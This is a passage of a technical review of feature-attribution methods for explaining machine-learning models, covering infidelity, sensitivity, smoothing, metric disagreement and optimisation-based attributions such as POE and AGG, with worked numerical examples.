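The extreme case is a single fixed perturbation $d = x - x_0$, which replaces the input with a baseline $x_0$. Infidelity is then zero whenever $\phi \cdot d = f(x) - f(x_0)$, which is completeness. For a digit image of 784 pixels, this is one equation in 784 unknowns. Every complete method therefore has zero infidelity, and so does a vector that assigns the entire difference to one arbitrary non-black pixel.

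The input can also cause ties. Deleting a pixel by setting it to zero does nothing if the pixel is already zero, so its score does not affect the predicted change. The handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset have black backgrounds, and Yeh and colleagues report that the matrix $A$ is always singular for them. The pseudo-inverse resolves the tie by picking the shortest of the tied vectors. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to $A$ also resolves it, and is equivalent to penalising the squared size of the scores. Both methods give a single answer by preferring small scores, which the definition of infidelity does not require.

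A third remedy changes the perturbations. Yeh and colleagues propose a noisy baseline, $x_0 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Then $A = dd^\top + \sigma^2 \mathbb{1}$, with $\mathbb{1}$ the identity matrix, and this always has an inverse. But the noise affects more than uniqueness. If the model is nearly linear around the baseline, infidelity becomes approximately

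$$\big(\phi \cdot d - [f(x) - f(x_0)]\big)^2 + \sigma^2\,\|\phi - \nabla f(x_0)\|^2.$$

The last term pulls the scores towards the model's gradient at the baseline, which is often a black image, rather than its gradient at the input the user asked about.

### A product of two features

The model $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ could represent a lender's rule of approving an applicant only if she has both a steady income and a guarantor. Deleting a feature means setting it to 0. At the input $(1,1)$, deleting $x_1$, $x_2$ or both reduces the output from 1 to 0.

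If only single deletions count, the forecast is perfect at $(1,1)$, which is also the gradient. But these scores predict a drop of 2 when both features go, and the actual drop is 1. If the three deletions are equally likely, the infidelity is

$$\tfrac13\big[(\phi_1 - 1)^2 + (\phi_2 - 1)^2 + (\phi_1 + \phi_2 - 1)^2\big],$$

and its minimum is at $(2/3, 2/3)$. Each forecast is then wrong by 1/3, so the mean squared error is 1/9. The gradient $(1,1)$ has a mean error of 1/3, all of it from the double deletion. The Shapley values $(1/2, 1/2)$ get the double deletion right and both single deletions wrong by 1/2, for a mean error of 1/6. They become the best attribution if the scores must add up to the output.

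| Objective | Best attribution | 
|---|---|
| Predict single deletions | $(1, 1)$ |
| Predict all three deletions, equally likely | $(2/3, 2/3)$ |
| The same, with scores that add up to the output | $(1/2, 1/2)$ |
| Predict the replacement of both features by noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | $(1/3, 1/3)$ |
| Predict only the double deletion | any scores that add up to 1 |

Each of these is optimal for its own objective. More generally, if the double deletion has probability $p$ and the single deletions share the rest equally, the best score for each feature is $(1+p)/(1+3p)$, which falls from 1 towards 1/2 as $p$ rises from 0 towards 1. The smallest achievable error is $p(1-p)/(1+3p)$. It is positive whenever $0 < p < 1$, because two separate scores cannot reproduce an effect that depends on both features together.

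Because the regression has no constant term, a feature that the model ignores can get a positive score. If we add a third feature of this kind, also equal to 1, and make all seven possible deletions equally likely, the optimum becomes $(5/8, 5/8, 1/8)$. The third feature's score makes up part of the average drop. Its Shapley value would be zero. Anyone who wants unused features to score zero therefore has to impose that as a constraint or choose the perturbations carefully.

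### Sensitivity, and what smoothing does to it

To measure robustness, Yeh and colleagues define the max-sensitivity of an explanation function $\Phi$ as

$$\max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\|,$$

the largest change in the explanation within a distance $r$ of $x$. It stays finite as long as the scores are bounded, whereas the rate of change of a gradient explanation can be infinite in networks with kinks, such as those built from $\max(0,x)$. As an objective on its own it is useless, since a constant explanation that shows the same scores for every input has a max-sensitivity of zero. Yeh and colleagues therefore ask whether one can lower the sensitivity of an existing explanation without making it less faithful.

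They smooth it by averaging the explanations of nearby inputs. They prove in their first theorem that the max-sensitivity of the smoothed explanation at $x$ is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original at the neighbours of $x$. This bound does not guarantee an improvement, as the cubic example of Tadesse and colleagues shows.

The theorem about faithfulness is more surprising. It bounds the infidelity of the smoothed explanation $\Phi_k$ by

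$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi_k, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \times \text{(average infidelity of } \Phi \text{ at the neighbours of } x).$$

Both constants concern the use of the neighbours' explanations to predict the effect of perturbations at $x$. $C_2$ is the share of the squared error that remains after averaging those explanations. It is never more than 1, and it is small when some neighbours overestimate the effect and others underestimate it, so that their errors cancel. $C_1$ is large when the model responds to perturbations very differently at $x$ and at its neighbours. With $C_1 = 0.04$, smoothing is sure to help only if $C_2$ is below 0.6 and the infidelity at $x$ is close to the neighbours' average. The bound requires $C_1 < 1/4$, because otherwise its denominator is not positive. The theorem as printed allows $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, which cannot be right because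 at $C_1 = 0.5$ the formula would give a squared error a negative upper bound.

Yeh and colleagues give a toy function of two variables $a$ and $b$ that meets the conditions. Its gradient alternates between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in narrow stripes. At $(20, 11.9)$ the gradient is $(1,0)$, as if $b$ had no effect, yet raising $b$ by 4 raises the output from 16 to 18. Averaged over a large neighbourhood, the gradient is close to $(0.5, 0.5)$, which predicts the rise of 2. By contrast, when a model is smooth and the perturbations are tiny, the gradient at each input already predicts their effect almost perfectly, so $C_1$ is close to 1 and the theorem does not apply. This fits the loss of faithfulness that Tadesse and colleagues found.

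In the experiments, smoothing usually helped. On MNIST, with noisy-baseline perturbations, it cut the gradient's infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84 and its max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23. Yeh and colleagues write that smoothing improved both measures for all explanations on all datasets, but some of their reported values did not change. For example, the gradient's sensitivity on CIFAR-10 is 1.15 both before and after smoothing. As they widened the smoothing neighbourhood on MNIST, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose.

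The attributions that minimise infidelity had the lowest infidelity because the test used the same perturbations they were optimised for. Their robustness was mixed. On ImageNet photographs, the attribution optimised for deleted squares had an infidelity of 0.04, against 0.15 for the next best method, but its sensitivity of 1.33 was the worst in the comparison.

Yeh and colleagues estimated the maximum in max-sensitivity from 50 random neighbours, which can only understate it and may do so badly in hundreds of dimensions. They also rescaled every explanation optimally before computing its infidelity. If that means multiplying by the best constant, then in the product example $(1,1)$ and $(1/2,1/2)$ would both become $(2/3,2/3)$ and have infidelity 1/9. The tables therefore compare the relative sizes of the scores within an explanation, and a method whose scores are all twice too large is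 not penalised.

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether low infidelity helps people. They built images with a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one model to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people saw explanations and said which half the model used. They were right 88% of the time with the infidelity-minimising explanation, and between 47% and 53% of the time with the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which is no better than guessing. Each figure rests on only 32 answers, and the perturbations for the infidelity-minimising explanation removed the left or right half of the image, the same distinction people were asked to make. The result is therefore good evidence for choosing perturbations to fit the question, but much weaker evidence that low infidelity helps people when the perturbations are generic.

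### One attribution for ten metrics

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, claim to have derived an objective whose solution is optimal on ten faithfulness metrics at once. Four of the metrics evaluate the attribution scores themselves, and six evaluate only the order in which the scores rank the features.

Infidelity is one of the four, but Guo and colleagues turn it back into a correlation between the summed scores of the deleted features and the effects of the deletions. A correlation ignores scale, so it is the same for $(1,1)$, $(2/3,2/3)$ and $(1/2,1/2)$. An attribution that is optimal for this version may therefore not be optimal for the squared error.

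The paper's central proposition is that, for a fixed way of measuring correlation and a fixed way of measuring effects, an explanation function is optimal on the four metrics if it attains the highest possible correlation for every input and every family of deletions. This is true but close to a restatement, because each of the four metrics is such a correlation for some family of deletions. A theorem extends the result to the six ranking metrics under the same assumption. Neither proof shows that such an explanation function exists.

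A single attribution vector can be optimal for every family of deletions when the model adds up separate, non-negative contributions, but not for the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$. Deleting nothing, $x_1$ and both inputs has effects 0, 1 and 1, while the summed scores are 0, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2$. Perfect correlation therefore requires $\phi_2 = 0$ and $\phi_1 > 0$. For the family of deleting nothing, $x_2$ and both, it requires $\phi_1 = 0$ and $\phi_2 > 0$, so no vector is optimal for both families. Leaving out the empty deletion does not produce a common optimum, because the three remaining effects are all 1 and correlation with a constant is undefined. Under the original squared error, no vector matches all three effects, since that would require $\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1$.

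Guo and colleagues call their equation analytically intractable, so they train a neural network to produce the scores instead. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so the network cannot mark a feature as counting against the output. The training rewards a high average correlation and similarity to explanations from existing methods, after a filter has removed those that do poorly on the ten metrics. They report that the network had the highest overall faithfulness on twelve tasks with images, text and tables. This may well be true, because a compromise can beat older methods on ten metrics without being optimal on any. For the product, the best correlation over all four deletions, including the empty one, is only about 0.82, which equal scores achieve. The experiments support the network as a fast approximate explainer that, once trained, needs no access to the model, but they do not support the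 claim that it approximates a ground truth.

### Why the metrics disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, start from the opposite expectation. They write a faithfulness metric as

$$\mathrm{Faith}(\phi) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\,[\ell(\omega)],$$

which they call the faithfulness functional. The distribution $\nu$ determines the comparisons, that is, which altered inputs to set against $x$. The rule $\ell$ assesses the model's response to each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ aggregates the assessments into one number. For infidelity, the comparisons are the perturbed inputs, the assessment is minus the squared forecast error, and the aggregation is the mean. Shanklin and colleagues rebuild eight existing metrics in this form so that each rebuilt version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

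They then prove that three of the eight metrics can contradict one another about the same prediction. Their model has four features, all equal to 1, and an output of 20. Deleting the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity here counts only these single deletions. The other two metrics depend on the two highest-scoring features. Sufficiency is the drop in output when only those two remain, so lower is better, and comprehensiveness is the drop when only those two are deleted, so higher is better.

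| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each metric, even though restoring a feature never lowers the model's output. The proof shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often they happen with trained models.

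With the same numbers, the explanation function that *DeepFaith* supposes cannot exist, even without the empty deletion. When a family has only two deletions, the correlation is highest only when the deletion with the larger effect has the larger summed score. So feature 1 must score more than feature 3 (effects of 12 and 2), and feature 2 more than feature 4 (3 and 1). Features 1 and 2 together must then score more than 3 and 4 together. But deleting 1 and 2 lowers the output by 14, while deleting 3 and 4 lowers it by 19, so the best correlation for these two deletions requires the opposite order.

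Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the metrics measure different quantities, rather than giving noisy measurements of the same one. One can read an attribution as a forecast of changes, as a ranking, or as a selection of the top few features, and each reading can be accurate while another is false. In the product example, changing only the comparisons reverses the result. Infidelity with single deletions scores $(1,1)$ as better than $(1/2,1/2)$, while infidelity with all three deletions gives the opposite order. Shanklin and colleagues propose settling such a disagreement by asking what the explanation is for.

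They apply this to the notices that US creditors must send to refused applicants, stating the principal reasons for the refusal. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed picking the reasons with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The joint effect of the first two is a product of two features like the one above, so each gets a Shapley value of 2, and a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named reasons. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

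An attribution chosen to predict the effects of single deletions would identify the pair instead, but it fails when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad and both are. Fixing one factor then changes nothing, so both score zero. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat such interactions, but they do find grounds for choosing the comparison applicant. The official interpretation of the rules gives as one example a comparison with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. An applicant who wants to improve also needs to know how she fell short of that mark, not of a perfect record. The explanation's purpose therefore determines some of the choices in the objective, but so far not all of them.

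### Optimising over attributions built from indicator functions

Once somebody has settled on a metric, one can ask which attribution methods maximise it. That requires a description of all the methods among which to choose, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, supply one. They begin with the simplest models, indicator functions, which return 1 inside a box and 0 outside. One decides what score each feature should get for every such box. Sums of indicator functions can approximate any continuous model on $[0,1]^d$. If the attribution of a sum is the sum of the attributions, and a small change in the model changes the scores only a little, the choices for the boxes determine the scores for every continuous model:

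$$\phi_j(x, f) = \int f(y)\, d\mu_{j,x}(y).$$

Here $\mu_{j,x}$ is a measure, which assigns weights to regions of the input space. Its value on a box is the score chosen for that box. Choosing an attribution method of this kind is the same as choosing the measures.

With the simplest choice for two features, the score of feature 1 is the model's average output when feature 1 keeps its value and feature 2 varies uniformly between 0 and 1. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ the scores are $(1/2, 1/2)$, which match the Shapley values with a baseline of zero only by coincidence. At $(1,0)$, where the output is 0, both Shapley values are 0 but the scores are 1/2 and 0. Because the scores are average outputs rather than contributions, even a model with a constant non-zero output gets non-zero scores. Taimeskhanov and Garreau accept such results because they consider completeness, and the rule that unused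 features score zero, too restrictive.

The optimum of infidelity also has this form when the perturbation distribution is fixed. With three equally likely deletions, solving $A\phi = b$ at $(1,1)$ gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac23 f(1,1) - \tfrac23 f(0,1) + \tfrac13 f(1,0) - \tfrac13 f(0,0),$$

a weighted sum of outputs, with some negative weights. Infidelity therefore selects one set of measures, by way of an objective about forecasts.

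Taimeskhanov and Garreau optimise a different metric, recall, for linear models $f(x) = w \cdot x$. The features that truly matter are those whose weight exceeds a threshold, and recall is the fraction of them whose score is at least $\alpha$ in absolute value. Each feature has a measure of total mass 1 that is the same for every input. The score of feature $j$ is then $w \cdot m^{(j)}$, where $m^{(j)}$ is the centre of mass of its measure, so searching over all measures reduces to choosing $d$ points in $[0,1]^d$. They prove that the optimal choices are those with $|w \cdot m^{(j)}| \ge \alpha$ for every feature $j$ that matters. The points for the other features can be anywhere.

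This leaves many methods tied, including some very poor ones. With $w = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, placing both points at $(1,1)$ gives both features a score of 1. Recall is perfect, although the model ignores the second feature. Precision would penalise this, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau examine it separately. They describe the theorem as a sanity check and a first step, and note that applying it requires knowing which features matter. For a linear model, one can read that off the weights, which makes the attribution unnecessary.

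## Trading faithfulness against robustness and simplicity

Minimising infidelity gives the attribution that best predicts the effect of perturbations at one input, but it does not limit how much the scores change between nearby inputs. Yeh and colleagues addressed these changes afterwards by averaging the explanations of nearby inputs, then checked how this affected faithfulness. Tadesse and colleagues' method, Property Optimized Explanations (POE), combines faithfulness and robustness in one objective with a weight for each, so the user decides how much faithfulness to give up.

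### Four losses and their weights

Suppose first that someone knows in advance all $N$ inputs that will need explaining. The candidates are then tables with one attribution $w_n$ for each input $x_n$, and POE minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{faith}} L_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_{\text{rob}} L_{\text{rob}} + \lambda_{\text{smooth}} L_{\text{smooth}} + \lambda_{\text{comp}} L_{\text{comp}}.$$

| Property | Loss | When the loss is zero |
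|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\sum_n \lVert w_n - \nabla f(x_n)\rVert^2$ | every attribution equals the gradient |
| Robustness | $\sum_{n,n'} S_{nn'}\lVert w_n - w_{n'}\rVert^2$ | similar inputs have the same attribution |
| Smoothness | $\sum_n\sum_{d,d'} \tilde S_{dd'}\,(w_{nd} - w_{nd'})^2$ | similar features have the same score |
| Complexity | $\sum_n\sum_d \lvert w_{nd}\rvert$ | every score is zero |

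The number $S_{nn'}$ measures the similarity of two inputs, and $\tilde S_{dd'}$ that of two features, such as neighbouring pixels. Robustness compares explanations of different inputs, while smoothness compares scores within one explanation. SmoothGrad never compares neighbouring pixels, despite its name, and Tadesse and colleagues found that its noise setting gave no control over smoothness on ImageNet photographs.

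The first three losses are quadratic in the scores, so setting the derivatives to zero gives a system of linear equations. The absolute values in the complexity loss have a kink at zero. Writing each score as the difference of two non-negative numbers removes the kink and gives a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Both problems are convex as long as the similarities are not negative, so every local optimum is global. With positive weights, the optimum also lies on the Pareto front, because any table with a lower loss on one property and no higher loss on the others would have a lower total.

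Tadesse and colleagues introduce complexity as the number of non-zero scores, but their loss sums the scores' absolute values, which is easier to minimise but also shrinks large scores. For example, if a model's gradient is $(3, 0.4)$ and the complexity weight equals the faithfulness weight, the optimum without the other two losses is $(2.5, 0)$. The small score becomes zero, as intended, but the large one also falls by 0.5.

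The same example shows how hard the weights are to set. If the model's output is a percentage rather than a fraction, its gradient becomes $(300, 40)$, and with the same weights the optimum is $(299.5, 39.5)$, which has no zeros. The squared losses grew by a factor of 10,000 and the complexity loss by a factor of only 100. The meaning of a weight therefore depends on the units of the model's output, and a user has to try several weights and look at the results.

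POE also accepts other definitions of the properties. One can measure robustness by the largest difference from a neighbour's explanation, as in max-sensitivity, which gives a linear objective with quadratic constraints. Faithfulness can be based on the function's output instead of its gradient, using the loss $\sum_n (f(x_n) - w_n\cdot x_n)^2$. For $f(x) = x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the attributions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1/2,1/2)$ all make this loss zero, so the other losses almost entirely determine the explanation.

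According to Tadesse and colleagues, no explanation can be optimal on all four properties unless the model is linear. Even a linear model is usually not enough. For example, the function $3x_1 + x_2$ has gradient $(3,1)$ everywhere, so the gradient is optimal for both faithfulness and robustness. But the smoothness loss is lowest when two similar features have the same score, and the complexity loss is lowest when both scores are zero.

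### A cubic function at two inputs

The function $f(x)=x^3$ has gradient 3 at $x=1$ and 12 at $x=2$. Suppose these are the only two inputs, their similarity is 1, and the robustness weight is a quarter of the faithfulness weight. The robustness loss counts the pair twice, once in each order, so the scores $a$ and $b$ should minimise

$$(a-3)^2 + (b-12)^2 + \tfrac12 (a-b)^2.$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $3a - b = 6$ and $3b - a = 24$, so $a = 5.25$ and $b = 9.75$. SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 1 gives 6 and 15.

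| Explanation | Scores | Faithfulness loss | Robustness loss | Total at weight 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 and 12 | 0 | 162 | 40.5 |
| SmoothGrad, unit noise | 6 and 15 | 18 | 162 | 58.5 |
| POE, robustness weight 1/4 | 5.25 and 9.75 | 10.1 | 40.5 | 20.25 |
| POE, robustness weight 1/2 | 6 and 9 | 18 | 18 | 22.5 |

The noise raises both of SmoothGrad's scores by 3 and leaves the gap between them at 9, which explains what Tadesse and colleagues found on cubic functions. Raising the first score by 3 and lowering the second by 3 reduces faithfulness by exactly the same amount, but it narrows the gap to 3 and so cuts the robustness loss to a ninth.

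POE and SmoothGrad are more alike than the table suggests, because POE averages gradients too. Its first score is $\tfrac34\cdot 3 + \tfrac14\cdot 12 = 5.25$, and its second is the same average with the weights exchanged. With only the faithfulness and robustness losses, the optimal table for any number of inputs is

$$W = (\mathbb{1} + 2rL)^{-1}\,G,$$

where $G$ holds the gradients, $r$ is the robustness weight divided by the faithfulness weight, and $L$ has each input's total similarity to the others on its diagonal and minus the pairwise similarities elsewhere. Each row of the inverse adds up to 1. SmoothGrad averages gradients at random points around each input, some of which nobody will ask about, and POE averages over the inputs that do need explaining.

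POE compares less favourably with SmoothGrad when a third input is added at $x=3$, with gradient 27. If only direct neighbours count as similar and the weights stay the same, the optimal scores are 6.4, 13.2 and 22.4. The middle score rises above its gradient of 12, much as it would under SmoothGrad, and only the last score falls below its gradient. On a long row of inputs, the optimum gains most of its robustness near the upper end, where SmoothGrad's average would include even steeper gradients from beyond the last input.

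SmoothGrad does better on functions that oscillate. One of the test functions of Tadesse and colleagues sums $x^2/10 + \sin(3x)$ over the features. Its gradient in each feature is $x/5 + 3\cos(3x)$, a linear trend plus a fast oscillation. Averaging over Gaussian noise with unit variance multiplies the oscillation by $e^{-9/2}$, about 0.01, and leaves the trend unchanged, so similar inputs get nearly the same explanation.

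The losses in the table measure faithfulness by closeness to the gradient. This is one definition of faithfulness, and it can mislead a user who is interested in larger changes. Going from $x=1$ to $x=2$ raises the output by 7, while the gradient at 1 predicts a rise of 3 and POE's score predicts 5.25. Going from $x=2$ back to $x=1$ lowers the output by 7, while the gradient at 2 predicts a fall of 12 and POE's score predicts 9.75. The squared errors add up to 41 for the gradient and about 10.6 for POE. POE is therefore much more faithful than the gradient when measured by infidelity with this one perturbation, even though it is less faithful by the table's definition.

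### An explanation function by regression

When requests arrive one at a time, the candidates are explanation functions $E$ instead of tables, and the sums in the losses become integrals over the whole input space. Tadesse and colleagues solve this version by turning it into Gaussian process regression.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance of the values at $x$ and $x'$. Tadesse and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\Lambda^2)$, under which nearby inputs have similar values and the length scale $\Lambda$ determines what counts as near. Starting from this distribution, regression uses noisy observations of the function at some inputs to find the most probable function given those observations. The resulting function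 also gives values at unobserved inputs.

In POE, the unknown function is $E$ and the observations are the model's gradients. All explanation scores vary around a common unknown mean $\mu$, which has its own Gaussian distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. For $N$ inputs drawn uniformly from the input space, Proposition 1 states that the most probable explanation function approaches the minimiser of

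$$\int \lVert E(x) - \nabla f(x)\rVert^2 dx \;-\; \iint \sum_{d,d'} \big(E_d(x) - E_{d'}(x')\big)^2\, K^{-1}_{dd'}(x,x')\,dx\,dx'$$

as both $N$ and $\sigma^2$ go to infinity. Here $K$ is a kernel over inputs and features together, and $K^{-1}$ is its inverse, the continuous counterpart of an inverted covariance matrix. The second integral contains both robustness and smoothness if one defines similarity as minus the corresponding inverse kernel.

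The proof compares log-probabilities. For Gaussian noise, the log-probability of the observed gradients is minus a squared error, and this squared error is the faithfulness loss. The log-probability of the explanation itself is minus a quadratic form in its values. Any such form splits into squared differences between pairs of values and a penalty on the square of each value. Letting $\sigma^2$ go to infinity, so that nothing is known about the common mean, removes the penalty on individual values and leaves the squared differences.

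Proposition 1 concerns a limit, and with few inputs the two problems can differ a good deal. For the cubic function at $x=1$ and $x=2$, let the explanation have a prior variance of 1 around an unknown mean, let the noise have variance 1, and let $\rho$ be the correlation that the kernel gives the two inputs. The regression then minimises

$$(a-3)^2 + (b-12)^2 + \frac{(a-b)^2}{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0$, the result is again 5.25 and 9.75, since the unknown common mean pulls both scores towards 7.5. But the similarity in Proposition 1 is zero when $\rho$ is zero, so the original objective would leave the scores at 3 and 12. With $\rho = 0.5$, which corresponds to a length scale of about 0.85, the regression gives 6 and 9.

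The proposition also leaves out a rescaling. It fixes the noise variance at 1 while the number of observations grows, so the observations increasingly outweigh the prior. After $N$ observations of the same gradient $g$, with a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, the estimate is $gN/(N+1)$, which tends to $g$. In the limit, the regression would return the plain gradient and ignore robustness. The noise variance must grow in proportion to $N$ to keep the balance that the objective prescribes.

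Defining similarity through an inverse kernel can also produce negative similarities. For three equally spaced inputs and a Gaussian kernel that gives neighbours a correlation of 0.5, the similarity is 0.89 between neighbours and −0.36 between the two outer inputs. The robustness loss therefore falls when the explanations of the outer two move apart, which conflicts with the usual idea of robustness. Choosing a kernel still gives a sensible-looking smooth explanation function, but the kernel itself is not the similarity measure in the loss.

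In practice, one computes gradients at a limited set of inducing points and runs the regression on those. Tadesse and colleagues compared the result with the exact solution for inputs known in advance, using functions of three features and 1,000 test points. As they increased the number of inducing points to 1,000, the total loss approached that of the exact solution roughly exponentially. They report the same pattern for ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, using up to 1,000 ImageNet photographs as inducing points. Both findings are empirical, and Proposition 1 gives no convergence rate.

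The choice of inducing points matters as well. In one-feature tests, 100 points placed around the input in question gave a smaller error than 100 points spread over the whole range, as long as they reached about as far as the length scale. The drawback is that every new request then needs its own regression, while points that cover the whole input space need only one. For image models, I suspect that neither scheme means much without a better kernel, since

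 two unrelated photographs tend to be about as far apart, pixel by pixel, as any other two. Tadesse and colleagues themselves advise choosing the similarity measure with knowledge of the domain.

### Mixing existing explanations

An older way to improve several properties is to combine existing explanations. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, describe a precursor by Bhatt, Weller and Moura, *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020). The 2020 paper proposed measures of average sensitivity and faithfulness, and combined an input's Shapley values with those of its nearest neighbours in the training data.

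Decker and colleagues' own method, which Tadesse and colleagues call AGG, takes $k$ attributions $\phi^1, \dots, \phi^k$ of the same prediction and forms the mixture $\phi^\omega = \sum_i \omega_i\phi^i$, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. It applies to any loss of the form

$$Q(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \gamma_1\phi - \gamma_2\rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma_1$ extracts some linear combination of the scores and $\gamma_2$ is the value it ought to have. Infidelity has this form, with the perturbation as $\gamma_1$ and the drop in output as $\gamma_2$. The loss of a mixture is quadratic in the weights, so finding the best weights is a quadratic program with only $k$ unknowns, however many pixels the image has.

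The first guarantee is an identity:

$$Q(\phi^\omega) = \sum_i \omega_i Q(\phi^i) - \mathbb{E}\sum_i \omega_i\lVert\gamma_1(\phi^i - \phi^\omega)\rVert^2.$$

The last term is never negative, so a mixture is at least as good as the weighted average of the attributions it combines, and it improves on that average more when they disagree more. For $f(x)=x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with three equally likely deletions, the attributions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each have an infidelity of 1/3. The disagreement term is 1/6, so the equal mixture $(1/2,1/2)$ has an infidelity of $1/3-1/6=1/6$. The best mixture is also at least as good as the best single method, because all the weight can be placed on that method.

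The second guarantee covers weights chosen using $m$ sampled perturbations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their loss is at most $C\sqrt{4\log(16k/\delta)/m}$ above the lowest loss any mixture can achieve, where $C$ depends on the size of the perturbations and errors. With seven methods ($k=7$), 50 samples and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about $0.79\,C$. Halving it requires four times as many samples.

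For each of 500 ImageNet photographs, Decker and colleagues chose weights using 50 samples and tested them on 200 new ones. On the image classifier ResNet18, weights chosen for faithfulness gave an infidelity of 2.60, compared with 2.92 for SmoothGrad, the best single method, and 2.93 for a plain average of all seven methods. Weights chosen for robustness raised the infidelity to 2.96, so the trade-off appears here too. For most methods, the best weights covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 across the photographs.

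Both guarantees compare AGG only with mixtures of the same attributions. In the product example, $(2/3,2/3)$ has the lowest infidelity, 1/9, but no mixture of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ can equal it because the scores in every mixture add up to 1. Decker and colleagues acknowledge that a weakness shared by all the methods can carry over to the aggregate, and recommend combining a diverse set of methods.

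AGG also chooses its weights separately for each prediction. To keep the sensitivity of a mixture quadratic, it has to apply the weights chosen at $x$ to the neighbours of $x$ as well, although each neighbour would get its own weights when it was explained. Tadesse and colleagues object that AGG therefore does not make explanations consistent across inputs. On the cubic function, mixing the gradient's scores (3 and 12) with SmoothGrad's (6 and 15) always leaves a gap of 9 if both inputs use the same weights. Even with separate weights, the best result is 6 and 12, with a total loss of 27 against POE's 20.25, because no mixture can bring the second score below 12.

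The other competitor in the tests is MOFAE, a multi-objective attribution method by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024). It runs a genetic search, which repeatedly alters and recombines a population of attributions and keeps the good ones. It returns several trade-offs instead of one.

### What the comparisons measure

Tadesse and colleagues compared POE with SmoothGrad, LIME, AGG and MOFAE on sums of cubes, exponentials, sines and similar functions, mostly of three features. They varied each method's settings and recorded the faithfulness and robustness losses of the resulting explanations. POE covered the whole range of trade-offs between the two losses, while the other methods covered a small part of it. On the cubic function, AGG and MOFAE also fell short of the trade-offs POE achieved. The results were similar with ten features, with a small neural network trained on solar flare data,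 and with ResNet-50 on ten photographs.

Tadesse and colleagues scored every method on the losses that POE minimises, so for inputs known in advance the other methods could hardly have achieved a lower total. The comparison therefore gives no independent evidence that POE's explanations are better. SHAP, for instance, did badly on several of the functions, but it divides the output among the features and was not designed to match the gradient. The comparison does measure how far popular methods are from the front, which nobody can know without computing it, and it shows that changing their settings does not move them along it.

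The choice of loss changes which feature an explanation ranks as most important. On the cubic function, Tadesse and colleagues also recorded how often two explanations agree on the top feature. SmoothGrad with noise of 0.00001, which amounts to the plain gradient, agreed with POE on 74%, 73% and 72% of inputs at three POE weights. So for about a quarter of the inputs, POE's top feature was not the one with the steepest gradient. SmoothGrad with noise of 1 agreed with the near-zero-noise version on only 68% of inputs. This difference probably comes from drawing too few noisy copies, because exact averaging on a sum of cubes adds the same constant to every feature's score and would leave the top feature unchanged.

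On low-dimensional inputs, POE was also the fastest. Its running time for one choice of weights rounded to zero, while LIME took 0.13 seconds, SmoothGrad 0.39, AGG 33 and MOFAE 41. But solving the equations directly takes a thousand times as long for ten times as many inputs, and a thousand photographs of 244 by 244 pixels, with one score per pixel, already involve about 60 million unknowns. Tadesse and colleagues name scalability as a limitation and suggest training a model to produce the explanations, which would give up the exact optimum.

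### Simplicity measured by frequency

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, approach the trade-off from the model's side. Many explanation methods average gradients, and an average of gradients is usually the exact gradient of some smoother function $\tilde f$. They define the explanation gap as

$$\int \lVert\nabla f(x) - \nabla\tilde f(x)\rVert^2\,dx,$$

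which is POE's faithfulness loss with $\nabla\tilde f$ as the explanation. For simplicity they use the expected frequency of the heat map, a weighted average of its spatial frequencies. Broad patches have a low expected frequency and fine grain a high one.

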